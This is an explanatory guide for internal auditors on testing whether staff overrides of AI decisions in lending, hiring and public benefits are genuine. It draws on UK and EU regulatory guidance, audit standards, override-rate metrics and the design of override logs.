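# How internal audit can test whether human overrides of AI decisions are genuine

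## What a human override is and what makes it genuine

A human override is a staff member's decision that departs from what an AI system recommended or decided. Banks use AI to score loan applications, employers to rank candidates, insurers to assess claims, and public agencies to check who is entitled to a benefit. Many of these organisations tell customers, regulators and their own boards that a person can overrule the system. Internal audit, which checks for the board whether an organisation's processes work as managers describe them, can find out whether that is true. To do so, auditors need to know fairly exactly how a genuine override differs from a hollow one.

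### One case, from output to outcome

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of £8,000. An AI system reads her application, credit file and bank statements and recommends refusal because of "irregular income". A loan officer receives the case, with the recommendation shown beside the file. The officer opens the statements and sees that the irregular payments stopped five months ago, when the applicant left freelance work for a salaried job. The file also contains her employment contract, as a scanned page that the system could not read. The officer changes "refuse" to "approve" and types a sentence of explanation. The bank requires a second signature on any changed decision above £5,000, so a team leader also looks at the file and agrees to the loan.

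The loan officer is the reviewer, the member of staff who sees the AI system's output on a case and can accept or change it. The override is the officer's change from "refuse" to "approve".

With small changes, the same example shows three failures that matter to an auditor. If the officer clicks "refuse" four seconds after opening the case, without looking at the statements, the officer is rubber-stamping, which means approving the AI's output without assessing the case. If the officer reads the contract, hesitates, and still refuses on the assumption that the system must have detected something, that is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. And if the team leader changes every overridden decision back to the AI's original answer, the officer's judgement makes no difference to the applicant.

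Automation bias affects even people who examine the case, including experts. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Making reviewers open the file therefore addresses rubber-stamping but not automation bias.

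The bank's records may look the same whether the officer refused in four seconds, refused hesitantly, or refused after a careful and correct reading, because in each case the system recommended "refuse" and the officer chose "refuse". This is much of why overrides are hard to audit.

Auditors also use "override" in an older sense. In financial auditing, "management override of controls" means that managers bypass checks that apply to everyone else, for instance by ordering a false entry in the accounts. Auditors hope to find no overrides of that kind, because they are misconduct. Human overrides of AI decisions are a safeguard, so a year without any is a reason to investigate further.

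### How an override process can be a sham

Reviewers may approve everything. Something close to this happened in Robodebt, the Australian government's 2016–2019 scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. The system compared tax records with the income claimants reported and generated debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

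Reviewers may also change a few cases to make the figures look good, usually the override rate, which is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the AI. A board or regulator may ask awkward questions about a rate of zero, and a manager can end them by letting staff know that a few changes a week would be welcome. Reviewers then choose cases where a change matters little, such as those with a borderline score or a small sum, and still let the AI's serious mistakes through. A target for the override rate is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends to deceive.

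Two further measures expose this. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 80 of them wrong, and compare three teams of reviewers:

| What the reviewers do | Override rate | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0% | 0% (0 of 80) | 0% (0 of 920) |
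| Change 50 cases picked at random | 5% | 5% (4 of 80) | 5% (46 of 920) |
| Read the files and change 50 cases | 5% | 55% (44 of 80) | 0.7% (6 of 920) |

The team that picks cases at random and the team that reads the files have the same override rate, but the random team corrects 4 mistakes and creates 46 new ones, while the team that reads the files corrects 44 and creates 6. In practice, nobody would have a list of the 80 wrong outputs, so an auditor cannot calculate the catch rate from the records and has to set up a test to measure it. The auditor can give reviewers planted errors, which are test cases with a known wrong output, and see whether they catch them. Another option is blind re-review, in which someone who has not seen the AI's output decides the same case again.

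### The conditions for genuine intervention

An override process is genuine when reviewers can overrule the AI, do so when the case calls for it, see their decision take effect, and suffer no penalty for it. Regulators and researchers have drawn up several lists of the conditions this requires, which overlap but don't quite match.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives five criteria for human review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have suitable training, and take into account the data behind it. The EDPS uses four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening, access to the relevant information,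 real agency, and "fitting intentions", meaning the reviewer is trying to prevent harm to the people affected. Neither list names time or freedom from penalty as a separate condition, but the EDPS adds both in its advice to organisations. Both belong on an auditor's list, because a reviewer can meet every ICO criterion on paper and still have only ninety seconds per case and a manager who dislikes overrides.

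People with formal authority to override a decision may not be free to use it in practice. In Poland's public employment service, for example, an algorithm used between 2014 and 2019 sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help each person received. Client advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but the EDPS reports that local managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

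Competence means knowing both the subject and the system, including where the system tends to go wrong. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers received risk scores for severe partner violence, often without enough training to interpret them, and sometimes followed the scores uncritically. Information means having the facts of the case as well as the score. In the loan example, the bank statements showed that the irregular payments had stopped, and the employment contract, which the system had not read, confirmed that the applicant now had a salaried job. A reviewer who saw only the recommendation and the words "irregular income" would have had no reason to disagree.

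How much time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving with deciding whether the photograph shows an offence. An auditor can start by dividing the reviewer's working time by the number of cases. A reviewer with 120 cases in a seven-hour day has an average of three and a half minutes for each, before subtracting breaks.

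Even without formal penalties, reviewers may hold back because they fear the consequences if they overrule the system and it turns out to have been right. Agreeing with a wrong output seldom carries the same personal risk, since the reviewer can blame the system. EU law already recognises this problem in platform work, where the Platform Work Directive protects staff who override automated decisions about platform workers.

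That leaves intentions, which an auditor cannot observe. They still matter. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from a system without that design. As the EDPS summarises the results, participants showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. People with the power to intervene may thus use it for ends other than the ones the safeguard exists for. The practical answer is to test results as well as conditions. A set of claims that an auditor can try to disprove would look like this:

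| Condition or result | The claim to test | A finding that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A reviewer can change any output before the decision reaches the person | The software offers no "change" option for some cases, or managers have told staff not to use it |
| Competence | Reviewers know what the system relies on and where it tends to fail | Reviewers cannot name a type of case in which the system is unreliable |
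| Information | Reviewers see the facts of the case, including facts the system did not use | The screen shows a score and no file |
| Time | The workload leaves room to read each case | Reading the files would take longer than the working day |
| Freedom from penalty | Overriding does not harm a reviewer's pay, rating or standing | Managers question overrides and never question agreements |
| Judgement | Reviewers change wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone | The catch rate is low or the false override rate is high |
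| Effect | Overrides last until the final outcome | Few overrides are still in force when the case closes |

The last row is based on the override survival rate, which is the share of overrides still in force when the case reaches its final outcome.

Tests of authority, competence, information, time and penalties show an auditor whether genuine review is possible, but tests of judgement and effect are also needed to show whether it works; those two alone would not explain why it fails. Organisations often have little evidence for either group of tests. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Research has a similar gap. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability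 for language models and found that the literature refers to human oversight without stating who does the reviewing, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. This gives organisations a reason to claim that a person does.

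In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, reported that the Dutch authority had fined the ride-hailing company Uber nearly EUR 825 million. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

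Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of the rule, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with new Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Vaswani and Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), written for the law firm Burges Salmon.

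The legal consequences of lacking meaningful human involvement have also changed. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". UK organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved, but they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An organisation that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved is likely to be making automated decisions without any of these safeguards.

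The ICO's guidance on these articles is still a draft, published on 31 March 2026, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May. The ICO's list of guidance in development gives "Winter 2026" for the final version, and its online advertising report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still describes the guidance as forthcoming. Auditors should treat the draft's wording as the regulator's current view, which may change. Its core is unlikely to change, because the ICO's guidance under the old Article 22, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, already required human involvement to be active and more than a "token gesture".

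The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any particular situation to "disregard, override or reverse" that output. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers (the organisations that use the system) must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

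Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to the cases discussed here. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI systems embedded in regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Some recent work, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still gives the old date. An internal auditor can use the two articles as a benchmark today, but should not report a shortfall as a breach.

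### What the ICO found among employers

Alongside the draft guidance, the ICO published a study of automated recruitment that checked whether claimed human involvement happened in practice. The ICO spoke with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. The employers used tools that score each candidate's suitability by analysing written applications or skills tests.

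Most employers told the regulator, the ICO, that the tools supported decisions and did not make them. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's study, employers generally said they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to manually select the candidates who went forward. They argued that this meant a human was meaningfully involved.

The ICO disagreed and concluded that many of the employers were likely relying on solely automated decisions for part of the process. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when they received many applications, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

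One case study in the chapter describes a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the hiring manager the rating together with the candidate's answers. The manager's training covered the need to review every score, but in practice the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. The manager had the information, the authority and at least some training, but did not assess the candidates the tool had rated red.

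An overall override rate can hide the fact that a reviewer checks only some of the AI's recommendations. Suppose the tool rates 100 candidates green and 300 red, and the manager reads all the green files, turns down 30 of those candidates, and rejects every red candidate at a glance. The override rate is 7.5 per cent, which suggests independent judgement, yet 300 people had no real review. An auditor therefore has to split the figures by the AI's recommendation before drawing conclusions from them. Mistakes are also harder to notice in the red group, because an employer soon finds out if it has hired an unsuitable person but doesn't see how a rejected candidate would have performed.

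The study cannot establish how common sham review is among employers in general. The employers talked to the ICO voluntarily, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) points out, and phrases such as "frequently saw" do not give a rate. Volunteers are probably more confident of their processes than most employers, which makes the finding more worrying. The ICO also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

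### Why each decision counts separately

The ICO states in its draft that the human should apply the criteria for meaningful involvement every time they make a decision about a person, and the red, amber and green example depends on this principle. Spot checks do not meet that standard because they leave some decisions unchecked. The law protects each candidate, borrower or claimant individually, so a careful review of one person's file does not protect the next person.

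Under the ICO's draft, human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision and while a change is still possible. A monthly check of 5 per cent of rejection letters does not meet this test, because 95 per cent of the candidates get no check and the rest get one after the letter has gone. Human work on the system's design does not count, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. Review on request does not count either. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which takes place during the decision, from human intervention, which a person can ask for after an automated decision. A bank whose staff look at a credit limit only when a customer complains is offering intervention.

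Auditors can still work with samples. A spot check used as a control is supposed to be the human review, but it leaves most cases unreviewed. Auditors sample cases to test whether the required reviews took place. If an auditor draws 60 rejections and finds 10 with no sign that anyone opened the file, the conclusion applies to the whole process, and correcting those 10 cases would not fix it.

A short review can meet the standard. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, though the review might be quite short. Some automatic steps do not count as decisions by the system. A business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts has made the decision itself, and the software only applies the rule. An auditor can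 reasonably set aside rejections that follow from a fixed rule, such as a legal requirement to hold a licence, and concentrate on those that follow from a score.

Employers may object that they buy these tools because nobody has time to read every application. The ICO acknowledges that the tools exist to reduce human labour. It lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards that Article 22C requires. An employer that chooses the second option no longer needs to show that a manager weighed each rejection, but it must show that rejected candidates learn how the decision was made and can get it reviewed by someone with the power to change it.

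## Who tests what, and what counts as audit evidence

A bank that uses AI to recommend loan refusals usually has several groups checking overrides before internal audit does. Team leaders review loan officers' work, the compliance department tracks the override rate, and a model validation team checks whether the AI system predicts what it should. Internal auditors add little by repeating these checks. They need to know how far they can rely on each group's results and which questions none of the groups is well placed to answer.

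### The three lines model applied to overrides

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, describes this division of work in its three lines model. First-line staff and managers run a process and are responsible for its risks. Second-line specialists, for example in risk or compliance, advise, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board independent assurance, which is a statement backed by evidence on whether the organisation's controls work. The IIA says the lines are roles, not departments, so one team or person can hold both first- and second-line roles.

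That account comes from a position paper that the IIA replaced on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the new version keeps the same core structure.

At the bank, the first line consists of the loan officers who review the AI's recommendations, the team leaders who countersign changes, and the head of lending, who decides how many cases each officer gets. The second line includes compliance staff, who check that the reviews meet legal requirements, and risk staff, who set limits and look for odd patterns, such as a branch that never overrides anything. It also includes model validators, who test the system's accuracy and can tell reviewers where it tends to go wrong.

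Part of internal audit's job is to check the other groups' figures, including whether they measure the right thing. Auditors also examine questions that managers have little reason to ask, such as whether staff are penalized for overriding the AI, and they can follow a case across departments. For example, a loan officer may approve an application that the fraud team later blocks because of the same AI score. Lending records an override, the fraud team records a fraud check, and possibly nobody knows that the override had no effect.

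Auditors don't have to do all the work themselves. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) quotes the professional standard that requires the head of internal audit to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work. Suppose the validation team has a list of 200 cases that the AI got wrong last year. The list could save the auditors weeks, but they should first ask how the team found the cases. If the team looked only at approved loans that later defaulted, the list contains no wrongful refusals, the errors that matter most to applicants.

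### Where independence fails

Suppose the compliance department has set a target range of 3 to 6 per cent for the bank's override rate, and reports every month that the rate is satisfactory at 4.5 per cent. Some loan officers stay within the range by overriding the AI in cases that hardly matter. If compliance investigated this, it might have to tell the board that its own target had made the override rate misleading.

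Moving compliance to a different reporting line would not fully solve the problem. The IIA accepts that second-line roles "are never fully independent from management", whomever they report to, because they form part of management's decisions. Auditors should therefore audit the target itself. They can ask who chose the target range and on what evidence, then compare the cases that officers overrode in the six months before and after it was introduced. A shift towards small loans and borderline scores would suggest that officers are choosing which cases to override in order to meet the target. But the mix of applications may have changed too, so auditors should make the same comparison for all reviewed cases.

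Internal audit can also lose its independence. If the head of internal audit ran the override monitoring last year, the audit team would be judging its own work. The IIA's position paper bars internal auditors from giving assurance on anything they run or have recently run, so someone outside the function has to do it. Auditors can still give advice. The work programme in *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, by Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues, encourages them to examine an AI system's controls from the start of a project, as long as they don't oversee the implementation. For example, an auditor can tell the bank that its override form has nowhere to record the evidence a reviewer looked at, but designing the form and approving its launch would be a management decision.

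Opinions differ on how much such overlaps matter. The IIA cites a survey by the Internal Audit Foundation and the accounting firm Baker Tilly in which 80 per cent of audit and risk professionals saw no risk to audit's independence from duties shared between the second and third lines. The respondents were assessing arrangements they work in, so the figure is better evidence of their confidence than of audit's independence. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance writer Norman Marks questions the model itself. He argues that the 2026 wording defines the second line so broadly that it might include finance, information security and even production supervisors, and he asks what board decision the model would change.

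When testing overrides, an auditor can write down who set the target, who monitors it, who can change it and whose bonus depends on it, because these facts matter more than the model's labels. If the same name appears more than once, the auditor needs evidence from somebody else.

### Design and operating effectiveness

For any control, auditors ask separately whether it would work if people carried it out as written (design effectiveness) and whether people do carry it out that way (operating effectiveness).

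Tortosa Illana and colleagues tell auditors to establish whether a weakness comes from a control's design or its operation. For example, a bank might require loan officers to read the applicant's file before confirming an AI's refusal. The design has failed if the officer's screen shows the AI's score but not the bank statements, because even a conscientious officer will miss errors that the statements would reveal. If the screen shows everything but officers confirm refusals without opening the statements, the operation has failed. The bank would fix the first problem by rebuilding the screen, and the second perhaps by reducing caseloads or changing what managers reward.

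It makes sense to test the design first, since there is little point in sampling 60 reviews if the design could not have worked. But design is harder to judge for human review than for most controls. An auditor can tell from a payment system's rules that it will block a duplicate invoice, but nobody can tell from a review procedure whether a loan officer who reads the file will disagree with a confident but wrong recommendation or give in to automation bias. If officers follow the procedure exactly and still correct only 20 per cent of the AI's errors, the design is at fault, even if its documentation looks sound. The auditor can discover this only by measuring results.

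### What each kind of evidence can show

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. The standard binds external auditors, not a bank's internal auditors, but the ranking is useful to both.

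| Kind of test | What the auditor does | What it can show about a refusal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks officers and managers how reviews work | How staff understand the task and what pressure they feel | People may describe the procedure and not their habits |
| Observation | Sits beside an officer during a normal shift | Which parts of the file the officer opens, and when | Officers take more care while an auditor is watching |
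| Inspection | Reads the log, case notes and system timestamps | That someone opened the file, and for how long | A file can be open on a screen while nobody reads it |
| Re-performance | Decides the case again from the same file | Whether the officer's decision was a sound one | The auditor may know less about lending, or may follow the AI too |

The last entry is the reason for blind re-review, because an auditor who knows the system recommended refusal is as susceptible to automation bias as the loan officer.

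The ranking holds "ordinarily", but overrides include an important exception. When a manager discourages staff from overriding, as some managers in Poland's employment offices did, the instruction seldom appears in writing, so the auditor is unlikely to find it by inspecting documents. Re-performing a case may show that the decision was wrong but not why. An interview with a reviewer may be the only way to find out. How much the auditor can believe depends on who is speaking. A head of lending has an interest in saying that officers review every case, whereas an officer who says "we were told to leave the reds alone" gains little and takes a risk. The auditor should still look for support, for instance by asking other officers separately and checking whether overrides of red cases stopped around the time of the alleged instruction.

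### Why a signature does not prove a review

Financial auditors faced a similar problem years before AI systems reached loan departments. Many companies rely on management review controls, in which a manager reviews a set of figures, investigates anything unexpected and signs. For example, a finance director might compare each month's sales with the budget and ask about large differences. The signature is easy to file and easy for an auditor to find. The PCAOB (2013) issued Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 after its staff had seen significant problems in audits of internal control over the previous three years. The alert covers the testing of management review controls, among other topics.

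In its account of the requirements, the Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the auditing profession, says checking that a manager signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control works. Asking management is also not enough. The auditor should examine what the reviewer did to identify and investigate significant differences, and what the reviewer concluded. The auditor should also consider the reviewer's competence and authority, how often the review takes place, and the information it relies on.

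In a review of AI output, a conflict between the AI's recommendation and the file is the equivalent of a difference from budget. Suppose an auditor draws 60 loan refusals, all signed off electronically by an officer, and finds that 14 of the files contain something that contradicts the AI's stated reason, such as the employment contract in the £8,000 loan case. The auditor then looks for any trace that the officer noticed the conflict, such as a note, a call to the applicant or a question to a team leader, and finds one in 3 of the 14. The bank can truthfully report that officers signed off 100 per cent of refusals, but there is evidence of investigation in only about a fifth of the cases that needed it.

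The auditor learns little from the other 46 files, because careful and careless refusals leave the same record, so a random sample can be inefficient. The auditor would learn more from 60 files that all contained a conflict, if there were a way to find them, such as searching for refusals in which the applicant had uploaded a document that the system could not read.

The 11 cases without a trace don't prove rubber-stamping either, since an officer may have seen the contract, decided that a five-month job was too recent to count, and not written this down. The auditor can ask the officers about these cases, preferably within days, and compare their answers with the timestamps. If an officer says she weighed the contract carefully but the case was open for only six seconds, her explanation is not convincing.

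The comparison with financial review is limited because a loan officer cannot skip small refusals. A finance director can choose to ignore differences of less than 5 per cent because errors that small don't change the picture the accounts give.

### Published criteria to audit against

An audit finding compares what the auditor saw with criteria for what should have been there, which the organisation has ideally already defined. The IIA's standards require auditors to check whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria for judging whether an activity meets its goals. If a policy promises "meaningful human oversight" without defining it, the auditor has nothing to test against, and that is itself a finding. The auditor can then take criteria from outside sources, preferably agreeing them with management before testing begins so that management doesn't first dispute them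 after seeing bad results.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit for AI, is the closest to a ready-made audit programme. It sets out two controls. The first is that reviewers have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge the AI's decisions. The regulator expects organisations to log overrides with reasons, give reviewers a manageable caseload and adequate training, and check reviews carried out by outside contractors. The second control guards against errors introduced by the reviewers themselves, and includes a process for reviewing decisions again if one person has been getting them wrong. Auditors who worry only about rubber-stamping could easily overlook the second control. The page still cites the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, so the toolkit's legal references need care.

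Auditors can find more detail on working conditions in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026). One part applies to any system whose outputs may affect individuals, and another to systems whose operators have the authority to intervene. The items include a maximum workload per shift, easy-to-reach override buttons, and a right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS also recommends analysing all overrides, sampling decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10 per cent, and planting errors.

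The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves and states that it is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". An auditor at a bank can still use it as a source of good practice. The auditor could report that the EDPS recommends a limit on cases per shift and the bank has none, but not that the bank fails an EDPS standard. The EDPS also warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, its design is deficient and the organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks. Auditors should pass this warning on to the board, because a high override rate may mean that the reviewers are doing their job and the system is poorly designed.

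Many of the items concern whether something exists, so an organisation could tick them from documents alone. Auditors have to turn each one into a test. For "override buttons are easily accessible", an auditor could ask for a test copy of the software and try to override ten different kinds of case, including those with the lowest scores. If the button is missing for two of them, the organisation was wrong to tick the item, even if its manuals mention the button.

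*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), takes a different approach. The AP says that the document is not a checklist, because not every question suits every process. Its four chapters are on the human reviewer, technology and design, process, and governance, and they cover workload, authority, training and monitoring. The document was a consultation draft that the AP planned to revise later that year, so auditors should take their final wording from the revised text.

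The draft's questions are most useful for interviews, such as whether reviewers can take into account circumstances that the algorithm ignores, and in what ways they can go against it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers that if reviewers have no room to judge whether other facts matter, the decision may still legally count as solely automated. It also gives an example of pressure that a log would not reveal, in which an intermediary handling insurance claims tells both the algorithm's designers and the human reviewers that decisions should not favour the policyholder too often. The reviewers and the algorithm would then agree, and an auditor who measured only their agreement would see nothing wrong.

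The work programme by Tortosa Illana and colleagues, written for the IIA's Spanish institute, is wider in scope. It covers governance, data architecture, data quality, performance, bias, the human factor, and the "black box" problem of systems whose reasoning is hard to inspect. It recommends human review as one control among many. The programme also calls for an inventory of AI systems, which an auditor can use to see where overrides should be happening. Any system in the inventory that has no override log is worth investigating.

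According to Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, 77 per cent of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. However, such an assessment can cover cybersecurity and data quality without testing any overrides.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also say that people can hold back or restrict a model if tests show that it is dangerous, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is true in practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that internal audit could help. They propose audits of the model, the technical systems around it, and governance, which includes release decisions, escalation and override controls. A governance audit might pick five releases and check what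 happened each time a safety researcher objected.

Gomez and colleagues base their case largely on a gap in outside checks. At the end of 2025, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research were testing particular capabilities and behaviours of models, and the labs also held security certificates. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was giving assurance on governance across a whole company, or on whether labs followed their own safety frameworks. Many of the labs have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It requires them to assign responsibility for assessing their risk processes and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but leaves open who does the assessing.

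Schuett (2024) made an early case for internal audit at these companies. Gomez and colleagues report that Schuett also identified the main difficulties: audits may slow down releases, they need rare technical expertise, and auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. On the first difficulty, Gomez and colleagues use a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would take place about once every three releases.

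They suggest auditing different things at different speeds, because findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, while governance changes slowly and is cheaper to audit. For expertise, they favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives them access to sensitive information in stages. These suggestions are reasonable on speed and skills but do less for independence, because reporting to the board protects an auditor only if the board is prepared to overrule the founder. A stock market listing would not necessarily bring an audit function soon either. *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) reports on a proposal to give newly listed companies up to five years to set one up.

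Outside evaluators moved closer to this kind of work in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that supervisors place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

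These evaluators publish their findings, which gives them an influence that internal auditors, who report privately to the board, do not have. But an internal audit function that follows the IIA's model chooses what to audit based on risk, with the board's approval, and has unrestricted access to people and data. An evaluator whose scope depends on an agreement with the company may never get to ask why managers set aside a safety objection.

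### US bank supervisors' reliance on internal audit

While Anthropic was borrowing the idea of the resident bank examiner, US bank examiners were handing some of their checking to internal auditors. When examiners find a serious weakness at a bank, they order the bank to fix it and later decide whether it has. In a statement released in November 2025, the Federal Reserve told examiners to stop repeating the bank's own validation of the fix and to rely on internal audit if they had rated it satisfactory.

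The current version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), is slightly more cautious. It instructs examiners to assess internal audit's validation of a fix first and rely on it if it is satisfactory. Examiners may still do their own validation if the audit function is ineffective, does not exist or has not validated the fix. They should not wait to see whether the fix lasts, and should issue a new finding if it fails.

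The consultancy Forvis Mazars (2025) described the original change as a shift in internal audit's role "from oversight to reliance", and expected tension where auditors and supervisors reach different conclusions. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports that risk managers warn the United States is replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise independence. Managers have a strong reason to press auditors for approval once that approval can close a supervisor's case.

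Suppose examiners criticise a bank because its loan officers confirm the AI's refusals without reading the files. The bank starts requiring a second signature. Internal audit samples 60 refusals, finds two signatures on each and validates the fix. If the examiner accepts this, the case is closed even though nobody has checked whether either signer read the file. The instruction for examiners to assess the validation could prevent this if the examiner asks what the auditors tested.

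Examiners may not see such a case. Guynn and Williams direct them towards material financial risks and away from procedures and documentation that don't threaten a bank's soundness. A sham review of loan refusals, even an illegal one, harms applicants long before it endangers the bank. Internal auditors at these banks should not assume that a supervisor will find what they miss.

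## The override log and what override rates can show

Two signatures on a loan refusal show that two people signed off on it, but not how they reviewed the case. To learn more, an auditor can start with the override log, which records what the AI system recommended in each case and what the reviewer decided. The override rate is calculated from this log. Both need checking before anyone relies on them, because the log may omit the most important overrides, and reviewers who work very differently can have the same override rate.

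### What a usable log records

A log has to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. If it lists only overrides, an auditor cannot calculate an override rate or see how long reviewers spent on the cases they left unchanged.

| Field | What an auditor can test with it |
|---|---|
| Case number and reviewer | Whether every case has an entry, and whether some reviewers never disagree with the AI |
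| AI output, confidence and system version | Whether reviewers treat weak and strong recommendations differently, and whether an update changed their behaviour |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the evidence against the AI's output was available at the time |
| Opening and decision times | Whether the reviewer could have read the file before deciding |
| Decision | Whether the reviewer agreed, changed the output, passed the case on or did nothing |
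| Reason | Whether the explanation fits the facts in the file |
| Later changes | Whether the decision lasted and, if not, who altered it |

What the reviewer saw is the hardest of these to reconstruct, because documents can be added to a file after the decision. If the applicant for the £8,000 loan had uploaded her employment contract two days after an officer refused her, the officer could not have considered it. An auditor can check this if the log stores a copy of the screen, or at least a list of the documents on file and when each one arrived.

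The decision field needs more options than "agree" and "override". Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for recording work that people and AI systems do together. They point out that existing software may not distinguish a person who declines to decide from a request that timed out. For example, a bank's system might confirm the AI's refusal automatically if no officer responds within 48 hours. Logging those cases as agreements would record reviews that never happened.

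CHAP also separates production use from "shadow" use, in which an organisation tries out a system before its outputs affect anyone. An auditor should leave shadow cases out of the override rate, because reviewers may disagree with the AI more freely when doing so has no consequences.

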